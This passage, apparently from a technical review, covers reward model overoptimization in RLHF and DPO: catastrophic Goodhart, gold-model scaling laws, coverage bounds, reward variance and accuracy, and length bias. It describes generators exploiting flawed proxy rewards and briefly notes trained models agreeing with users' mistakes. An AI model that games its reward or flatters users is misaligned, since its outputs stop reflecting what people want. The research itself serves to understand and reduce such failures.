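Developers might hope that the KL penalty would protect them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors it may not. Their proof constructs a generator that behaves like the reference model except that it writes outputs scoring above some very high threshold t with probability c/t. Those outputs are worth at least t each, so they raise the average score by about c or more. If the reference model writes them with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly

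(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q ).

With the 1/x³ tail, a threshold of one million and c = 10, the new generator writes an output that scores above the threshold once in 100,000 attempts, and the reference model would do so once in 10¹⁸. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, although the average score has risen by at least 10. A higher threshold brings the divergence closer to zero. If the tail were exponential, with q = e^(−t), the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the same rise in average score would require a divergence of about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) at any high threshold.

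The new generator still behaves like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem assumes that true quality is light-tailed, but it doesn't require error and quality to be independent. It guarantees that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true quality could still improve.

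They also prove that weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed.

This result depends heavily on independence, as a small example from the same paper illustrates. Let quality be standard normal, and suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly. For mediocre outputs, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. But a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre output with a lucky error than from an output that is really that good. However strictly developers select on the score, the average true quality never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the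 calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range.)

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random token sequences and ordinary chatbot outputs. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but the best they found scored only moderately well and were extremely improbable. A generator that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

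The pass-or-fail rewards that developers use for checkable answers rule out this failure, because a reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no tail. Training on them can still reinforce a wrong answer that passes the check.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges to find out when the true reward starts to fall. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

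As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score, R, followed a simple curve for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 5.9 nats. The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to that point, still predicted the gold score well at 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

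Developers would want to stop at the peak of the curve, where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2 (round numbers, not fitted ones), the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain is about 1.8. The gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak's d, compared with twice for best-of-n. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

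Gao and colleagues link part of the shortfall in α to the kind of selection in the normal example, where part of every improvement is noise. They attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit. Optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in those pairs, and the gold score will fall once extra length stops making answers better.

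Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

In a comparison of only two sizes, the larger generator did not exploit the proxy more. The generator with six billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with work by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards further, reaching higher proxy rewards and lower true ones.

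In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalised generators had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods' gold scores were much more similar at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence.

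The curve for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what fresh labels would be worth. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stretches, each covering a distance of d/k, and fit a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

The last term is the benefit of refitting. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and the prediction must fail for large k because the curve does not hold over very short distances.

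One of their examples shows both overoptimization and the weakness of using a gold model to measure it. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters. The best of 10 outputs was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so by the experiment's definition it was better than the sponge answer.

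Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. In ordinary training, the labels can also differ from what people want. The gold and proxy models were also both built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that human judges would have caught.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

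√min(log M, K).

The derivation uses a simplified model of training. Each response in a large pool of possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The base generator picks a relevant response without knowing the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained generator can use the M comparisons, and its gain Δ is its average reward minus μ. Two separate arguments each give an upper limit on this gain.

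The limit from KL divergence uses an inequality from information theory. For any function f, the average of f under the trained generator is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base generator. Let R be the reward of the chosen response and take f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the base generator R is normal, and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

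Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from data follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about any others, so picking an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The generator can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses relevant to the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of those. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. A slightly more careful calculation gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

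Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. The logarithm appears because exceptional responses are rare, so doubling the number of candidates adds little to the expected quality of the best one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a generator can come close to the limit. If developers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, the labels give a full ranking, and the generator can choose the best relevant response. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so when M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

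This suggests that developers should let the KL divergence K grow in proportion to log(pM) during training. With less divergence, they would not get the full benefit of the labels, and with more they would risk overoptimization. In the formula, however, the gold score levels off and never falls. The proof assumes that the reward model gives each response the best possible estimate of its reward given the labels, so choosing responses with higher scores never lowers the expected reward. A fitted reward model has no such guarantee, which is why the gold score can fall in practice.

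To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold model, so all the preferences came from a model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparisons used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot comparison site, with 300 pairs of responses for each prompt. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000.

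For each proxy, the team took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and found the n at which the best-of-n choice had the highest average gold score. They fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to these peak gains at ten dataset sizes. They repeated this with a second method, which reweights the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores to imitate the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In some runs they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gains that each curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings.

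| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over plain log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two curves fit about equally well, and log M fit slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The paper's summary reports fits of 97% to 99%, but the range was 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy labels, which are closer to human labels.

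Under either curve, extra labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%, from √6.40 ≈ 2.53 to √12.61 ≈ 3.55. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add about 9%. The measured gain may not grow by exactly these percentages, because the fitted curves also include the constant a.

In this experiment, a larger M always meant more prompts, so the curve may partly reflect the benefit of covering more subjects. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The rule for K is less well tested than the dependence on M, because the largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, whereas log M reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset, and nobody knows the value of p for real prompts.

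Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and generator training for future work. Both their methods choose among responses already generated by the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the generator changes with every update and can end up producing outputs that no sample of 8,192 responses from the reference model would contain.

### Why a low test error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs like those it was trained on. Low error on that test doesn't guarantee that training against the reward model will produce a good generator, because optimization changes how often the generator produces each kind of output.

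Suppose nearly all of a reference model's outputs for a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Once in 10,000 attempts, the reference model writes an output with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores it 10. The average squared error is only 10² / 10,000 = 0.01, so the reward model looks very accurate. A test on 1,000 random outputs would include no bad output about 90% of the time.

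A generator trained against this reward model with a KL penalty has a target distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β). With β = 1, the bad output gets 45% of the probability, and with β = 0.5 it gets 99.98%. Best-of-n with 10,000 samples would select it 63% of the time.

How far the proxy can mislead depends on how much more often the trained generator writes certain outputs than the reference model did. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's outputs, and define the coverage coefficient of a generator π as

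C = average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the outputs y that π writes.

C is 1 if the two models are identical, and it is large if π often writes things that the reference model rarely does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between a generator's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most √(C · ε²). In the example with β = 1, C is about 2,000, so the bound is √(2,000 × 0.01) ≈ 4.5. Training amplified the small test error (ε² = 0.01) into an actual gap of 45% of 10, which is also 4.5.

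A cleverer way of using the scores can't always avoid the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider every method that samples from a reference model and consults an imperfect reward model. They measure regret, the amount by which the chosen output's true reward falls short of what a better generator would achieve. For any such method, they prove, there is a case in which the regret is at least

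¼ · √(C · ε²),

where C is now the coverage coefficient of that better generator. If it always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 100 attempts, C is 100. With ε² = 0.01, the regret can then be at least 0.25, however many samples the method uses. The reward model has been tested too rarely on the answers that matter for anyone to rely on its scores for them.

Best-of-n can also do worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues prove that it can match the best possible performance when developers choose n well and the reference model covers good answers very thoroughly, but that it overoptimizes when n is too large. They observed the same pattern on the GSM8K maths problems, which have known answers, so the true reward was correctness and no gold model was needed. As n grew, the outputs chosen by an open reward model became more accurate and then less accurate, while their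 proxy scores stayed high.

A slightly more accurate proxy can still be exploited. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of generator can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, they proved that when every possible generator is allowed, two different rewards meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Aouad and colleagues describe the exception, where the two rewards rank all generators in the same order and so differ only trivially. The theorem doesn't establish how much true reward a generator would lose or whether training would produce the harmful change.

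### Overoptimization in DPO

Generators trained with DPO also overoptimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons. It used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same difference of log-probabilities, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, so the win rates reflect a model's judgement.

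With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the generator moved away from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, the generator was often best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, and it got worse over the rest of the first pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO.

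A small example from the paper shows how this can happen without a reward model. A prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The two labels cancel out, so the DPO loss is lowest when the trained generator also gives A and B equal probability. That is true of a generator that writes A and B half the time each, and of one that writes them 0.5% of the time each and C the other 99%. Both have the same loss, so the labels can't determine which one training produces.

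A separate reward model would also have to estimate C's score, but the KL penalty in reinforcement learning would discourage a large move toward C unless that score was high enough to outweigh the penalty. In DPO, any error in the implicit reward for C immediately becomes an error in how often the generator produces C.

This can happen even without contradictory labels. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Both can become less probable in the process, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability goes to other outputs. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. In the summarisation experiments, however, win rates improved at first as the preferred summaries became less probable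 and declined only after the probability had fallen further, so a falling probability for the chosen outputs is not in itself a sign of failure.

Theoretical work attributes the problem to coverage. In Song and colleagues' proof, as summarised in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), DPO needs data that covers all the outputs a generator might move to, whereas reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs coverage only near the reference model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues add that without this broad coverage, DPO can produce a generator much worse than one whose outputs the data covers well. They also point out that DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning both treat the estimated reward as exact. Both methods therefore favour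 the answer with the higher estimate, even when the other answer would be safer because its estimate is nearly as high and much more certain.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty does too little to correct this when training on a fixed dataset. The coverage coefficient, C, suggests why. Suppose the generator moves 1% of its probability to an output that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but C rises from 1 to about 101, so the reward model's error could affect the result about ten times as much. Their alternative, a one-line change to DPO, also penalises the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, so it discourages moves like this one. They prove that it reduces overoptimization. Barla and colleagues object that the proof assumes the comparisons were sampled from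 the reference model, which is false when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of larger ones.

Someone has to sample outputs during DPO training and judge them to decide when to stop, because the loss doesn't show the right stopping point. Barla and colleagues call the loss on held-out comparisons unreliable because it is only loosely related to the quality of the generator's outputs. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size. Developers may still use held-out comparisons to choose between DPO and a reward model.

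## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better generator?

A more accurate reward model usually picks better outputs in best-of-n, but it doesn't reliably train a better generator. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the labels. Developers like this measure because it needs only labelled comparisons and is quick to compute, whereas testing how well a reward model trains a generator takes a full training run.

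A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs of outputs it ranks. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of outputs from various models, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores what the current generator writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model fitted only to pairs of the generator's own outputs with one fitted only to pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The first ranked 66% of the generator's pairs and 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, while the second ranked 59% and 76% correctly. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would favour the second model, although reward models of that kind were poor at training the generator.

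### Perfect ranking with a weak training signal

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with 100% accuracy can still train a generator arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient multiplies each output's update by how far its score is from the average. If the outputs the generator is likely to write all get nearly the same score, the updates are tiny even when the order is right.

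Reward variance measures this spread. For a prompt x, it is the average over the generator's outputs y of

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )²,

where r̄(x) is the generator's average score on that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. With scores limited to a fixed range, outputs that the generator almost never writes add almost nothing to it. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one generator and low variance for another.

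Suppose a generator gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, so the reward variance is 0.25. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so the variance is 0.0001. Both rank the answers perfectly. The initial push toward the good answer is that answer's probability times its advantage. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second.

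A weak push at the start would matter less if it soon grew stronger. The theorem rules out rapid growth. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The constant depends on the length of the outputs, the KL penalty and how strongly the network responds to changes in its weights. In the example, V is 2,500 times smaller with the second reward model, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer. The actual delay can be worse. For a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each output, the minimum grows as V^(−1/2), which gives a factor of 50.

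A reward model that misranks nearly every pair of outputs can also train such a generator quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs, and the reward model scores one excellent output 1 and gives the others scores near 0, in reverse order of quality. Of the 499,500 pairs, it can correctly rank only the 999 that include the excellent output, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet training against it quickly moves probability to the excellent output.

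Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance 100-fold, but it would also amplify the sampling noise in the gradient. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that such scaling didn't change their results.

### Testing the theory on Pythia

In the main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B against six reward models. They used a gold model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so the results don't measure human preferences. They relabelled about 33,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with ArmoRM and fitted five reward models, varying the share of prompts that used pairs of the generator's own outputs from 0% to 100%. The sixth was ArmoRM itself, with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but nearly eliminated the differences between scores on those prompts.

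They put all the reward models on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 sampled outputs.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
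| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training, the gain in gold reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with on-policy accuracy at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain at 0.94. Combining them makes sense because variance affects how fast the proxy score rises, and accuracy affects how much of that rise is real improvement.

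For the first couple of epochs, training against a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training against ArmoRM itself. The common scale helps explain this. Because each reward model's scores have an overall standard deviation of 1, its variance is roughly the share of its score variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which doesn't indicate which answer is better and which the baseline removes. The share was only about a quarter for ArmoRM but 63% for the proxy fitted entirely to on-policy pairs, so that proxy gave a stronger gradient.

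With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when generators were trained on the proxy reward models, and it could fall as they overoptimized the proxy. This is because even the best proxy misranked about a third of on-policy pairs.

### How much the experiment establishes

With only six reward models, a measured correlation of 0.83 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.98. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy also depends on the artificial sixth model. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five fitted models identically, so those five can't show which property mattered.

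Shrinking the scores on half the prompts also has nearly the same effect as deleting those prompts. The team used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. GRPO does, which would largely undo the shrinking.

Variance was a much weaker predictor when the team repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B. The table gives correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

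| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled to equal average variance | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The combined measure worked in every repeat except the last, where the fitted reward models had similar variances. The runs were also short, lasting at most six epochs, each covering only half the prompts.

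In another experiment, the team trained six generators against four public reward models. These reward models had very different scores on RewardBench, the benchmark used to test DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. The other columns show the gain in ArmoRM's score, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Pythia-2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
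| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.272 | 0.099 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 | 0.140 | 0.248 | 0.096 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 | 0.131 | 0.248 | 0.091 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.243 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depended on the generator, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and its gains in gold reward were among the smallest. However, RewardBench scores predicted the gains better than the paper's argument might suggest. For all three larger generators, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also gave the largest gain, although its lead on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was smaller than the variation between runs.

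### Where accuracy decides the result

In best-of-n, the reward model only has to rank the best output first, so the distance between scores doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, since it selects the sample with the highest true reward. An imperfect reward model has no such guarantee, and two that each rank about 80% of pairs correctly can differ in how often they rank the best output first.

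Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. To label the answers, programs checked whether they followed precise instructions, people verified the maths and safety examples, and two language models had to agree on factual accuracy. In the same paper, 113 reward models each chose among 16 outputs from Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter SFT model on seven other tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in code and maths.

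Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The generator initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on Tülu 3's preference data had raised that average to 60.3. The table shows five of the runs. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable.

| Model the reward model was built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
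| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RL | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models came from the Tülu family and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet the nine generators trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Very low benchmark scores did predict bad results, as when a reward model deliberately trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 and its generator scored 38.0.

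The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the generator, although it was the best of the 17 at choosing among samples. It was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with Tülu 3 but had different later training. All three reward models built from it did badly in PPO, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the mismatch with the generator. Low reward variance on Tülu's outputs is one possible mechanism. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

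These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't reflect any later decline a reward model led to. A reward model's accuracy may matter more when developers can't evaluate checkpoints as closely.

### Mistakes that do not slow training

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but some mistakes hardly affect training and a few speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accurate score for a mediocre output can hold a generator back. Suppose the generator writes the best output 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, and an output's advantage is its reward minus that average. The push on each output is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the best output and 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre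 one. The mediocre output gains probability much faster and soon crowds out the best one. The generator can then take a very long time to shift from the mediocre output to the best one.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98. The push on the best output becomes 0.01 × 1.98 ≈ 0.020 and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative, so training goes directly to the best output. The proof assumes that raising one output's probability doesn't also raise the probability of similar outputs. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning the mediocre one first may do no harm.

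Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for sufficiently rare outputs have little effect over a fixed amount of training. But the maximum probability these outputs can have for the result to hold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a flaw that is harmless in a short run can still dominate a long one.

One experiment tested the danger of mediocre outputs on a task whose answers a program could check, so no gold model was needed. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both. In some other cases with an equally large initial gap in difficulty, partial credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

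For learned reward models, the team proposed a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse outputs all score below the generator's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce them. They compared it with ordinary accuracy using 13 reward models and four generators, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

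Other tests of benchmarks have had similarly mixed results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and trained-model performance among the top reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

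*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning. The accuracy of their verdicts on the HelpSteer3 benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the generators trained with them. A score based on checking both their verdicts and their reasons predicted performance better. However, the reward models' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would lower the correlation even if accuracy were a useful measure.

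## Which reward-model errors have turned up in trained models?

The best-documented errors in reward models are high scores for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Training on these scores has made generators write longer answers and agree with users' mistakes more often.

These errors can have several causes. Labellers may have chosen the worse answer. The reward model may exaggerate a slight tendency in the labels, such as long answers winning a little more often. A scoring rule that developers wrote by hand may reward the wrong thing. To find the cause, researchers compare the labels with the scores, or change one part of the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

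### Long answers

Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama generators against those reward models. The first set, WebGPT, contains people's choices between answers to general questions. The second, Stack, contains pairs of answers from the technical question site StackExchange, with the better one labelled by upvotes. For the third, RLCD, a language model was instructed to write a better and a worse answer, so the labels involve no human judgement.

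| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score that remains between answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

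The WebGPT labellers chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length accounted for almost the whole rise in score. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of the labellers' choices, and length was one of the few features it could use to predict them.

The reward models' behaviour during training supports this explanation. They gave the two answers nearly equal scores on most comparisons. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

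Singhal and colleagues then removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores no longer correlated with length, but its accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned little else. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels can't have been the main cause there. The change worked best on Stack, where the correlation disappeared and the new generator's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but language-model judges preferred the new answers to the ordinary PPO generator's 57% of the time. Because the team changed only the comparisons, the Stack result is experimental evidence that the imbalance caused the longer answers.

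In another experiment, a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length replaced the reward model. The judges, again language models, preferred the resulting generators to the starting models about as often as they preferred generators trained on learned rewards: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the formula did but won only 48% of the time, so training for length had evidently changed something else about the answers.

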